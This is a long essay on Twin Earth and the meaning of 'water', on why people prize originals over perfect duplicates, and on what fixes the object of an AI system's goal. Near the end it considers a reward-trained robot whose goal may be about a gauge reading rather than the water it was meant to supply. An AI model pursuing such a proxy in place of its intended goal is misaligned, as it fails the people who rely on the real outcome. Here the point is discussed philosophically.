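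To test the link between water and H2O, Barbara Malt (1994) asked people to estimate the percentage of H2O in familiar liquids, only some of which English speakers call water. On average, their estimates were 91 per cent for tea and 83 per cent for salt water. They were right that brewed tea contains proportionally more H2O than seawater. Yet people call salt water a kind of water and do not say the same of tea.

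Malt's participants gave higher estimates of H2O content for waters than for other liquids, but the estimates for the two groups overlapped considerably. She also had people rate how typical each water was and how central it was to human life. Typicality correlated more closely with centrality than with estimated H2O content. She concluded that whether people call a liquid water depends a good deal on where it comes from and what they do with it.

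The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea *is* water with something added, and that people say "tea" because the word is more informative. On this view, Malt had measured how people name things rather than what they believe those things are. The psychologist Paul Bloom suggested as a compromise that people think of water both as a natural substance and as something like an artefact, with functions. In Medin and Ortony's terms, the placeholder could hold a belief about composition or one about use.

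Malt's results suggest that a high proportion of H2O, which tea has, is not enough to make people call a liquid water. This doesn't contradict Putnam's Twin Earth claim that H2O is *necessary* for a liquid to be water, since every water on Malt's list contained plenty of it.

Malt wondered whether chemists would answer differently. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian chemists with other Italians. On average, the non-chemists estimated that waters were 69 per cent H2O and other liquids 51 per cent, while the chemists estimated 96 and 68 per cent. In both groups, a liquid's importance in human life correlated strongly with how typical a water it seemed (0.87 for non-chemists and 0.80 for chemists), but its estimated H2O content did not correlate significantly with typicality.

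H2O did make some difference to the chemists. Once the researchers took centrality into account, estimates of H2O content slightly improved their predictions of the chemists' typicality ratings, but not of anyone else's. Chemists also grouped salt water, sulphurous water and swimming-pool water together, perhaps because each contains a well-known dissolved chemical. They were also more willing to accept that even liquids with "water" in their names are "only partly water", but they accepted these liquids as types of water about as often as other people did. Years of handling chemicals seem to have given them a stricter notion of water, which they use alongside the everyday one.

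### Surveys about Twin Earth

In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) put Putnam's case to 600 people recruited online, of whom 391 passed two comprehension checks. Some of them read about a liquid, a metal or an animal that matched water, gold or tigers in every observable way but had a different underlying structure. They then chose one of three statements. For the liquid, the choices were that it is water, that it is not water, or that it is water in one sense but in a deeper sense "not truly water at all".

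| Story | Both, in different senses | Is one | Is not one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Metal like gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Animal like a tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Only a quarter gave Putnam's answer, that the liquid was not water. Other participants read about a liquid that also differed from water in its observable properties, and 81 per cent of them said it was not water. So the resemblance greatly affected people's answers, although on Putnam's theory it should have had no effect.

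These figures probably understate support for Putnam's answer. The gold and tiger stories end with scientists reporting that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification", and a reader who has just been told that may well hesitate to say flatly that the metal isn't gold. Tobia and colleagues took the stories word for word from another researcher, Corcoran, so that they could not slant the wording themselves.

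The setting also affected people's answers. In a second experiment, with 456 participants, some read that a university had to provide students with water for a practical test, and others read that a town required approval for home pools of water. There were matching rules about gold and tigers. Participants were more willing to count the lookalike as the real thing under the town's rule than under the university's. The researchers found the same pattern with a more realistic case, genetically modified salmon, both online and among 193 graduate students, nearly all at elite American universities. Carelessness or a lack of education is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

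In three further experiments, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (*Reports from Twin Earth*, 2019) also found that ordinary speakers give weight to both appearance and underlying nature. But their participants' judgements came in degrees. The more closely a new sample resembled the familiar ones, the more inclined people were to count it as the same kind.

### Two senses or one?

Tobia and his colleagues prefer the explanation that "water" has two related senses. A liquid must have the right composition to be water in one sense, and the right observable properties to be water in the other. "Book" similarly can mean a bound stack of pages or the text printed on them. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon defend the related view that a kind term sometimes refers in the way Putnam proposed and sometimes refers to whatever fits a description, depending on the conversation.

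The rival explanation is that "water" has one sense, and people weigh both structure and appearance when they apply it. XYZ would then be a borderline case, like a man of five foot eleven whom people hesitate to call tall. Someone who can't decide might well choose the statement that XYZ both is and isn't water. The effect of the setting is also compatible with this explanation, because the weight people give to structure and appearance could vary with the setting. Similarly, sugar and vitamins both affect whether orange juice is healthy, and how much each matters can vary with the occasion.

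If "water" has two senses, people should agree firmly that the liquid is water in one sense and firmly that it isn't in the other. Tobia and colleagues asked 182 people to rate their agreement with each half of this mixed answer separately, from 1 to 7. Across the three lookalikes, agreement averaged 4.73 that the thing belongs to the kind in a sense and 4.39 that in a sense it does not. Both averages are only a little above the midpoint of 4, which is roughly what one would expect if the word has one sense and the lookalikes are borderline cases. The graded judgements in *Reports from Twin Earth* also fit the one-sense view better.

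The most direct test of the two-sense view went against it. In *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), a team that again included Haukioja gave 600 people stories about lookalike samples and used three different sets of questions. The answers did not fit the idea that "water" has two extensions, but were consistent with Putnam's view that underlying nature is the only criterion. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) re-examined the linguistic evidence for "dual-character" concepts, the category to which Tobia and his colleagues assign water, and are not convinced that any exist.

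The results may conflict partly because small changes in method alter what people say. In *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?* (2023), Machery, Olivola and colleagues ran three studies with 1,723 people, the first in ten countries on four continents. According to Mazzuca and colleagues' summary, Indians and Indonesians gave more essentialist answers than Americans about lemons that an explosion had turned into something like oranges, but less essentialist answers about a newly discovered liquid just like water. Countries therefore can't simply be ranked from more to less essentialist. Machery and colleagues also found that answers depended on whether the story involved a transformation, like Keil's, or a discovery, like Putnam's, and that rewording the question changed the answers even when the story stayed the same.

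The evidence so far somewhat favors the one-sense view over the two-sense view, but neither explains all the results. There is stronger evidence that people's answers about XYZ vary with the setting, the country and how the question is asked.

### Does Putnam need a majority?

One could defend Putnam by saying that researchers surveyed the wrong people. On his theory, as Martí puts it in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can help determine what their words refer to. Most people could then be wrong about XYZ, just as everyone in 1750 would have been. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes the mechanism behind such theories: people fix a term's reference by applying it to samples, then pass on the ability to use it. They can do both without having sound opinions about hypothetical cases like Twin Earth.

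This defence is weaker than it looks. The people of 1750 were wrong because they didn't know the chemistry, but the survey participants had read that the liquid had a different structure, and many still said it was water in a sense. If they were mistaken, they were mistaken about their own word. Putnam's theory also depends on speakers intending "water" to cover whatever is the same liquid as their samples. If hardly any speakers had that intention, the theory would not describe how most people use the word.

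But the intention does not have to be universal, or even the only one a speaker has. The first and last figures for the liquid in the table add up to 79 per cent, which is the share of participants who accepted at least a sense in which it was not water. If even one ordinary sense of "water" works as Putnam said, Oscar and his twin can differ in what they mean while being the same inside, which is all externalism needs. A critic would have to show that nobody uses the word in that way, and the surveys do not come close to showing that. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, likewise think it is far from clear what sort of variation in people's answers would count against externalism.

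The surveys are stronger evidence against the claim that XYZ is simply not water. Putnam himself became less strict about that claim. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, he wrote in 1990 that people may describe an imaginary case as one in which water is not H2O, "as long as it is clear what situation you are describing".

### Writing "water" into an instruction

An engineer can't rely on the word "water" alone to give a robot's instructions the kind reading or the role reading. Suppose a robot is ordered to bring the laboratory a sample of water and not to fill the garden pool with water without a permit, and the only liquid nearby is XYZ. If the robot interprets the orders as the survey participants tended to, it will be more likely to count XYZ as water for the second order than for the first. The purpose of each order helps settle the reading. "Keep the tank full of water"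 doesn't indicate its purpose, so the robot would have to find out what the tank is for.

Writing "H2O" would exclude XYZ, but tap water is not pure H2O, so the robot would need a threshold. If it accepts any liquid that is at least 95 per cent H2O, tea would qualify, and the robot may fill the tank with it.

The engineer may also be a poor judge of whether the instruction is clear. In Machery's studies, people with more education gave more essentialist answers, notably about water. An engineer with a degree might therefore assume that "water" means H2O, while the people who drink from the tank would accept any liquid that served the same purpose.

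## Why do people value an original over a perfect duplicate?

If someone drained the tank and refilled it with fresh H2O, the goal would still be satisfied on the kind, role and appearance readings, and the tank's owners would probably agree. But many people would object if someone swapped their wedding ring for an atom-for-atom copy. The copy is the same kind of thing, does the same job and looks the same, so none of the three readings explains the objection. These people want one particular ring, and only its past distinguishes it from the copy.

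This interest in an object's past differs somewhat from the essentialism in the surveys and the raccoon stories. *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019) points out that people take an essence to be inborn and shared by a whole category, whereas each object acquires its own history. Children care a good deal about who owned a cup, though they don't seem to think that cups have essences.

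### The copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed 43 children aged three to six a machine that appeared to duplicate anything, and gave them the chance to exchange an object for its copy. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* explains that the machine was a conjurer's cabinet and that an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the replicas.

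The children did not object to copies in general. Glenn (2010), in *Significant Objects Meme (18)*, quotes the journalist Jonah Lehrer's report that they chose the duplicate of an ordinary toy, a "stretchy man", 62 per cent of the time. With so few children, this is not clearly different from an even split. But the children responded differently when the object was the blanket or soft toy they took to bed every night. Hood said that a quarter of them refused to let the machine copy it, and that most of the others wanted the original back. (Gelman and Echelbarger write that most refused, but Hood's own figure is probably more reliable.) Lehrer counts four refusals, so the result comes from a small group.

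A child might have refused the copy because it would smell wrong, or because the machine might have made a mistake. The second study makes these less likely as general explanations. Hood and Bloom showed six-year-olds a metal goblet and told them it was special, either because it was made of a precious metal or because it had once belonged to the Queen. The children thought a copy of the precious-metal goblet was worth as much as the original, but they often valued the Queen's goblet above its copy. If they had distrusted the machine, they should have valued both copies less.

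Hood and Bloom compare the children's reasoning to adult ideas of an invisible essence in an object. Another experiment that Gelman and Echelbarger describe suggests that such an essence would have to be rather personal. By the age of three, children preferred their own scuffed and discoloured toy to a new one of the same type, but they thought the researcher would prefer the new one. They evidently valued the old toy because of its past with them, not because they believed it had some hidden merit that everybody should want.

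### Contact, credit or resale?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations of why an original is worth more:

- *Hidden essence:* the original has an invisible property that copying leaves behind.
- *Contagion:* physical contact with a person leaves something of that person in the object, which would explain where the essence came from.
- *Credit for the original act:* the original is the result of an achievement, and the copy is not.
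- *Market value:* people want the original because others will pay for it.
- *Association:* the original reminds its owner of a person or an event.

Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, tried to separate contagion from market value and association. In their first experiment, each participant named a celebrity or an acquaintance who was very moral, very immoral or a mixture of the two, then imagined owning that person's sweater, watch and gloves. Participants valued the belongings of famous people and of good people more. Fame strongly affected how much they thought others would want the items, while the owner's character had more effect on how much they themselves wanted to touch them.

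The second experiment, with 455 people, was more direct. Each participant considered buying a sweater that had belonged to a celebrity they admired or despised. Some read that it had been one of the celebrity's favourites, and others that the celebrity had never opened the box. Contact made people keener to buy an admired celebrity's sweater but, if anything, less keen to buy a despised one's. Telling participants instead that demand for the celebrity's things was high made them more willing to buy in both cases. Resale value therefore matters, but it does not easily explain why contact had opposite effects. Association does not easily explain the results either, since a sweater in an unopened box still belonged to the celebrity.

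This evidence has weaknesses. In *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, Chan, Jin and colleagues calculate from the published statistics that contact explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in willingness to buy a despised celebrity's sweater, an effect that could be due to chance. They also note that contagion and association may be hard to separate, because imagining a person wearing a sweater strengthens the mental link between the person and the sweater. They knew of no published direct replication when they planned their own, with 1,200 Americans. In *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, Chambers (2025) announced that a body that reviews studies before data collection had accepted their plan.

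Other findings fit contagion fairly well. Sterilising a celebrity's possession lowered its value. In *Transforming Celebrity Objects*, altered objects kept their extra value only if they were made of parts the celebrity had touched, as if the essence were a residue. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* reports a similar pattern in real auctions, where items generally sold for more if the celebrity had probably handled them a lot. The relation was slightly negative for the possessions of the fraudster Bernie Madoff. But contact made no difference to the price of items that sold for over $10,000, perhaps because their buyers were thinking about resale.

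Contact cannot fully explain why people value originals, though. The original pressing of the Beatles' *White Album* ran to about three million copies, and those with low serial numbers have sold for more than those with high ones, even though nobody supposes that the Beatles handled them. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred low serial numbers even when physical contact was equal, apparently because those copies seemed closer to the origin. A digital file, which nobody has touched, could also have this kind of value.

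### Originals in art

In 1937 *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold for £1.8 million as a Vermeer. Its value collapsed when people learned that Han van Meegeren had forged it, although the painting itself had not changed. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why people value originals more than duplicates.

Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes two experiments. In one, 180 people valued two similar paintings of a covered bridge. Those who read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence gave the paintings similar values. Those who read that the second artist had copied the first valued the second painting much less and the first one more. Credit for the original act explains this difference. Rarity does not, because everyone knew that only one of each painting existed, and contact with the artist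 does not, because in both stories an artist had painted each picture by hand.

In the other experiment, 256 people read about a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if machinery had done most of the work, but the method made far less difference to how they valued the furniture. Contagion alone would predict the same effect for both. People seem to care about the maker's touch mainly when they regard the object as an expression of its maker. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports similar evidence from a later study by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith. Participants were less willing to treat a duplicate of an artwork as continuing the original than a duplicate of a tool, but they were more willing if the artist had made the duplicate personally.

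*The Mind in the Object* reports experiments that varied whether an object was handmade or machine-made, and whether its symbolic content came from a person or from software. These differences affected how people valued symbolic objects, but not functional or merely decorative ones. Touch, scarcity and creative performance could not explain the effect. The paper proposes that people value a symbolic object as the expression of a human mind. If so, a machine-generated poem might seem to lack something, but machine-generated wallpaper would not.

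Children may also begin to value originality later than they begin to care who owned an object. Gelman and Echelbarger report a study in which children guessed that people would pay an average of $98 for an ordinary flag pin and $62,657 for President Obama's. The children placed no extra value on original creations, such as the first teddy bear, but adults did.

### Moon rocks and a president's sweater

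Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that made exact copies. Each participant considered one object and judged the value of both the original and the duplicate. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine participants' judgments of the object's price, their wish to own it and whether it belongs in a museum.

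| Object | US: original | US: duplicate | India: original | India: duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous artist's painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Participants in both countries valued the original bone and rock well above the duplicates, by similar amounts. No person made or owned the originals, so an artist's achievement or a celebrity's touch can't explain the preference. Arguably, the duplicates were not the same kind of thing, because a bone that never belonged to a dinosaur is not a dinosaur bone, whatever it is made of.

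For the painting and the sweater, Indian participants saw much less difference between original and duplicate than Americans did, and for the sweater the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because some of them cared little about Kennedy. In a second experiment, with 609 people, the sweater belonged to the participant's favourite living celebrity. Indians did value the original more than the duplicate, but the gap was still larger among Americans. Gjersoe and colleagues suggest that Americans attach more importance to individual people. Someone who believes that Kennedy left a trace in his sweater still has to care about Kennedy to want it. Weaker belief in contagion among Indians is an unlikely cause, because other studies have found them more concerned about contamination than Americans.

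These scores probably exaggerate the preference for originals. Participants read the original's market price beforehand, and the scale for their own estimates stopped at that price, so nobody could price the duplicate higher. Even so, most duplicates scored at least half as high as the original, which suggests that people also cared about what the objects were like.

### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that duplicates experiences. A person connected to it could have the experience of writing a great poem, or of loving someone and being loved in return, while floating in a tank. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life, and the person forgets having made it. For any goal, the machine satisfies only the appearance reading. Nozick expected people to refuse to connect, which would suggest that they care about more than how their lives feel.

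The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of participants refused the machine in a 2014 test by Dan Weijers, and 71 per cent in a 2018 test by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. But they may have refused because of status quo bias, the common tendency to prefer leaving things as they are, since Nozick's question asks them to give up the only life they know.

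In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality. But De Brigard used several versions of the story, and that figure appears to come from one in which the real life is in a maximum-security prison. People who turned down that life may still value reality quite highly.

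Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half of his life in the machine and had enjoyed that half more. According to Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), 54.5 per cent of 82 participants chose the machine for him. This is a large change from Nozick's version, although status quo bias may not explain all of it, since people may also choose differently for strangers than for themselves. The result suggests that status quo bias inflates the usual figures. It does not suggest that people are indifferent to reality, since nearly half still chose it for the stranger even though it meant considerably less pleasure for him.

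Rowland asked participants to compare two equally pleasant lives, and over 90 per cent said that a stranger should choose the real one. Of these tests, this is the closest to the duplicate experiments. However, participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, so even a very slight preference for reality would have produced the same figure.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the possible explanations and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning. But those users know they are in a virtual world and can log off to see their families. In another study, some philosophers who refused the machine gave reasons such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these answers as failures to follow the rules, because Nozick's question concerned only what is good for the person choosing.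 The answers are still good evidence about what people want, because a man who loves his son wants his actual son to be well, and a convincing imitation would not give him that.

Status quo bias also poorly explains most of the results of the duplicate experiments. The participants who valued Kennedy's sweater owned neither the original nor the copy, and the children with ordinary toys were happy to take the duplicate. The bias could have contributed to children's refusals over their own blankets.

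### Utility that depends on the past

A utility function over states of the world can express a preference for reality, because a climber on a mountain and a person in a tank dreaming of one are in different physical states. A preference for an original over its perfect duplicate cannot be expressed this way, because the two are in the same physical state.

Suppose a machine copies a child's blanket. In history *h*₁, the original goes back to the bed and the copy goes into a cupboard. In history *h*₂, someone puts the copy on the bed and the original in the cupboard. Let *f*(*h*) be the physical state of the world at the end of history *h*, and suppose that the two histories leave no differing traces, so that both end in the same state *s*. For any utility function *U* over present physical states,

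*U*(*f*(*h*₁)) = *U*(*s*) = *U*(*f*(*h*₂)).

The child prefers *h*₁ to *h*₂, perhaps valuing them at 10 and 3. No *U* can express this preference, because *U*(*s*) would have to be greater than itself.

Real exchanges usually leave traces, such as a memory or camera footage, and a utility function over the whole present state of the world could depend on them. But if utility depended on the footage, an agent could increase its utility by forging the footage. A more natural solution is to define utility over histories, or to add to the state a label *ℓ* that records which blanket is the original, so that utility becomes *U*(*s*, *ℓ*). The label stays with the blanket when somebody moves it, and a copy gets a new label. Two physically identical states can then differ in value.

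An AI system that acted for the child would have to keep this label up to date by tracking the blanket's provenance. Gelman and Echelbarger compare authentication to the chain of custody for evidence in a criminal trial, and the system would need a similar record for the blanket. If a robot washed both blankets together and lost track of which was which, it could not identify the original by scanning them. If a given blanket has probability *p* of being the original, putting it on the bed has an expected value of 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 6.5 when *p* is one half. If the robot had kept track of the original during the wash, it could have put that one on the bed, for a value of 10.

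What a provenance record must include depends on why the owner values the original. A collector who cares about contact needs to know who touched which parts and whether anyone has washed them since. Someone who cares about artistic achievement needs to know who had the idea and who copied it. A dealer may need only a certificate that buyers will believe, even if it is false.

A Twin Earth case can also use ordinary objects instead of imaginary chemistry. Two children who are internal duplicates could each be attached to one of two duplicate blankets. Each child would want their own blanket, so the two would want different objects.

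### Is the preference a mistake?

Some preferences for originals do rest on false beliefs. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that people expect to perform better at sport with equipment that a star athlete has touched. There is no reason to think that the athlete's touch improves performance, and a buyer who understood this might be content with a cheaper racket. One can also argue that a difference nobody could ever detect affects no one's life. For example, if the parents swapped the blankets while the child slept, the child would sleep just as well.

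A preference that begins in magical thinking can survive without it. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that contagion effects are not unambiguously irrational in judgements of art, even if magical thinking is their source. A collector can know that no essence of Kennedy remains in a sweater and still want it because Kennedy did in fact wear it. The case for crediting an artist is stronger still, because Vermeer's achievement was different from that of his forger, van Meegeren. The argument that undetectable differences don't matter also proves too much, since it would equally justify replacing a man's son with a perfect imitation, provided that the man never found out.

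A sensible test is whether the preference would remain if the person knew all the relevant facts. The athlete's fan would probably fail this test, and the collector would pass. An AI system that suspected its owner's preference rested on a mistake could tell the owner the facts, but it should not secretly substitute the copy just because the owner would never know.

It also shouldn't treat everything as irreplaceable. The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* observes that every object is irreplaceable in some sense, since each has its own history, and argues that evaluation should begin with authenticity but not end there. Even a toothbrush has its own history, for example, but most owners would gladly replace it with a new one.

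## What makes an AI's goal about one thing rather than another?

An engineer can decide that a robot should collect H2O, or look after one particular blanket, but the decision alone does not give the robot that goal. Something about the robot, its past or its surroundings must make its goal about H2O rather than XYZ, clear liquids in general or the reading on a gauge. Metasemantics is the study of what gives a word or state its content. Philosophers developed its main theories for people and animals, and they disagree about how to apply them to machines.

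Whether an AI's word "water" refers to H2O is a separate question from whether the AI has a goal about water. A chatbot that can only answer questions might write, "Water boils at 100°C at sea level." Its word "water" may well refer to H2O, in which case the sentence is true. But the chatbot does nothing that tends to fill a tank or protect a river, so there is no reason to credit it with a goal about water. A printed "Save water" sign is an even clearer case, because the word on it refers to water but a sign has no goals. Conversely, a robot that learned to fetch water by trial and error could have a goal about water without having any words.

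### Can an AI have goals?

The case that some AI systems have goals rests largely on language agents, which are programs built around a language model. A language agent stores observations, plans and aims as text, and repeatedly prompts the model for its next action. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes one in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans.

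Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has desires on most of the theories philosophers hold:

- *Dispositional theories:* a system desires an outcome if it tends to do things that would produce that outcome, were its beliefs true. The agent's behaviour tended to bring about a party.
- *Interpretationist theories:* a system has desires if treating it as a rational agent explains its behaviour well. Without the goal of a party, the agent's many conversations would have little in common.
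- *Representational theories:* a desire is an inner representation that helps to cause behaviour. The sentence about the party sat in the agent's memory and affected what it did.

Dispositional theories ask so little of a system that even a simple robot trained with rewards might qualify.

Language agents may have no desires on other theories. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system that cannot be conscious has no desires. Psychofunctionalists identify desire with whatever state plays the role that psychology finds desire to play in humans, and a language agent may be too unlike a human inside to have such a state. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer the hedonic theory by pointing out that a person could act from duty without any pleasure. They say little against psychofunctionalism beyond noting the complaint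 that it is chauvinistic.

Language models are trained to predict tokens, the short strings of characters they read and write. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from this, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, that if a model has any implicit intentions, it intends to predict the next token. But token prediction would explain the behaviour of every agent in Smallville equally well, so it can't explain why this one organised a party and its neighbours did not. To explain that, we need to cite the goal in the agent's memory. It is still open whether such a goal is a desire in the full human sense, but if a state steers behaviour towards an outcome, we can ask which outcome that is.

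### Causal history

Two machines can serve as test cases. The first is a robot without language that learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that actions followed by a reward become more likely. It received a reward whenever a float gauge showed that a tank was full, and the liquid in training was always H2O. The second is a language agent with a robot body. Nobody trained it to fetch water, but its engineer typed "Keep the tank full of water" into the file that holds its goals.

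Kripke and Putnam explained reference by causal history. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides Kripke's account into two parts. First, someone fixes what a word refers to by pointing at a thing or describing it. Other speakers then pick up the word and pass it on, and it keeps its reference as long as each intends to use it as the previous speaker did. The engineer's word "water" has such a history, which leads back to the H2O in Earth's rivers. If the language agent inherits the word's reference, its goal is about H2O, as on the kind reading.

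The reward-trained robot has no inherited word to fix what its goal is about. H2O affected its sensors during training, but so did the gauge, the tank and the lamp above it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites Fodor's argument that such causes do not settle what a state represents. Unless something else singles out one of these causes, the robot's causal history does not determine what its goal is about.

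### Do language models inherit the reference of their words?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a language model's words may refer for the same reason people's words do. Suppose ants crawling in sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing about anyone. Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence to a friend after reading it in a very short article. His statement is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about Peano. Luke knows nothing else of substance about Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. The name he uses refers to Peano because its history leads back to Peano.

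A model trained on the same article has never met Peano either, and some critics conclude that it handles only the shapes of words. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that its inputs are words with histories, even if the model has no access to those histories. They don't claim to have proved that the model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the word, and perhaps on whether it can have a minimal intention to use words as others do. Their last example is Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language from a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, which suggests that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human and has intentions, so the example doesn't show whether a speaker whose intentions are in doubt can refer.

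In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replied that history alone cannot fix what a word refers to. The history of "water" involves H2O and no XYZ, which explains why the word doesn't refer to XYZ. But every sample of H2O also contains oxygen, so the same history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Speakers might defer to chemists, who apply the word to pure H2O and not to pure oxygen, but they would have to defer to just the right uses. Chemists also use the word for drinking water, and Weisberg showed that even in the laboratory what they mean by it depends on the experiment. It is hard to see how ordinary speakers could defer to the right uses without any beliefs or any ability to tell the uses apart.

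This problem arises for people as well as machines. Something, perhaps early speakers' intention to name a liquid, settled that "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen long before anyone trained a language model. The model would only need to inherit that reference. But as Ostertag stresses, Kripke held that to inherit a name's reference, a new user must intend to keep it. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not intend this, so they are not referring to the emperor.

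Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and therefore no intentions, but argues that their words still refer. He observes that Kripke's condition could either require an intention to conform or only rule out a conflicting intention, like that of the aardvark's owner. A model without intentions satisfies only the looser reading. Ants satisfy it too, so reference also requires a link between the model and earlier speakers. Koch thinks training provides this link and preserves reference. If he is right, a model's word can refer to water even if the model has no goals.

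Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that intentions do more than maintain a word's reference. Suppose a baseball bat is stuck in the window and Sita, believing it is an animal, says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that she spoke falsely, so her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about. They argue that a language model has no such intention, and that its words have only the "ersatz meaning" that readers give them by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them.

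Part of their evidence, that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about, is true of the number the model receives for the word but not of the vectors (lists of numbers) it then computes. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Coenen and colleagues, who found that in BERT, an early language model, the vectors for an ambiguous word formed a separate cluster for each sense.

Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments resembles a Twin Earth case. If English speakers had written the same sentences but meant very different things by them, a model trained on their texts would have had the same weights. They infer that a model's outputs do not depend on what its training text means. An externalist can accept this and still hold that the two models' words refer to different things, just as the two Oscars' words do even though the Oscars say and do the same things with them.

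The language agent's goal depends only partly on this dispute, because a human engineer wrote "Keep the tank full of water", and that instruction has a meaning even if the model's own sentences have none. It is less clear whether the agent's goal has to match the instruction. Suppose the agent sees a lake of XYZ through its camera, writes "water found" in its memory and starts pumping. If its word "water" refers to H2O, the note is false, and the agent has made a mistake by the standard of its own goal. If its words have no meaning of their own, it has only failed to do what the engineer asked.

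### Function and training

Teleological theories make content depend at least partly on functions in the biological sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. The philosopher Ruth Millikan traced these functions to natural selection. Suppose a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive because it carried information about flies. Then the same activity in today's frogs has the function of carrying that information, and so it represents flies. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that, besides having been selected for, the state must guide behaviour in the right way. The paper argues that Millikan's theory therefore explains what a state represents in a creature that already uses representations, but not how the first representations arose.

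Training can take the place of evolution in such a theory, since it too preserves the internal states that lead to success. But it is hard to say what the reward-trained robot's states succeeded in tracking, because a tank full of H2O, a tank full of clear liquid and a high reading on the gauge always occurred together during its training. The frog raises a similar problem, because the small, dark, moving things in its pond were mostly flies. A defender of Millikan can say that flies mattered because they fed the frog, not because they were dark.

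By the same reasoning, the robot's goal doesn't seem to be about H2O specifically. The reward that shaped its weights depended on the gauge, and XYZ would have raised the float just as well. The goal seems to be about either a high reading or liquid in the tank, and the theory doesn't clearly settle which. The engineer could have improved matters by having a chemist test every tank and withhold the reward for anything but H2O. The difference between H2O and XYZ would then have affected which weights survived, although the goal could be about the chemist's approval instead.

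The theory is harder to apply to the language agent. A state connected with the word "water" may have survived training because it tracked how the word is used in sentences, or because information about water itself helps to predict what people write about water. The engineer also typed the instruction to fill this tank after training, so training never acted on it. One could reply that training selected a general ability to follow instructions, whose function is to bring about whatever an instruction asks for. But then the goal gets its object from the meaning of the engineer's word, and the theory needs something like causal history to supply that meaning.

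A well-known objection to Millikan's approach concerns Swampman, an exact duplicate of a man, created by accident. No selection or learning shaped Swampman, so if all content comes from evolution, he has no thoughts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that such a system could acquire content once it learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. On this view, a robot whose weights came from a random number generator would have no goal on its first day, even if it spent that day filling tanks.

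### Function and present use

Dispositional theories of desire look at how a system would act now, given its beliefs, and not at its past. They apply easily to both machines, but they don't settle what the goal is about. Suppose one of the machines pumps XYZ into its tank. It may want H2O and believe, wrongly, that the lake holds H2O. Or it may want any watery liquid and believe, correctly, that the lake holds some. Both descriptions predict the same pumping. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* notes that theories based on use often leave much indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine them with theories about the information a state carries.

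An engineer could try to test which of the two descriptions fits the machine's goal by telling it that the liquid is XYZ and seeing whether it empties the tank. The language agent can respond by emptying the tank or by leaving the liquid there. The reward-trained robot cannot understand the message, so nothing in its dispositions favours H2O over watery liquid as the object of its goal.

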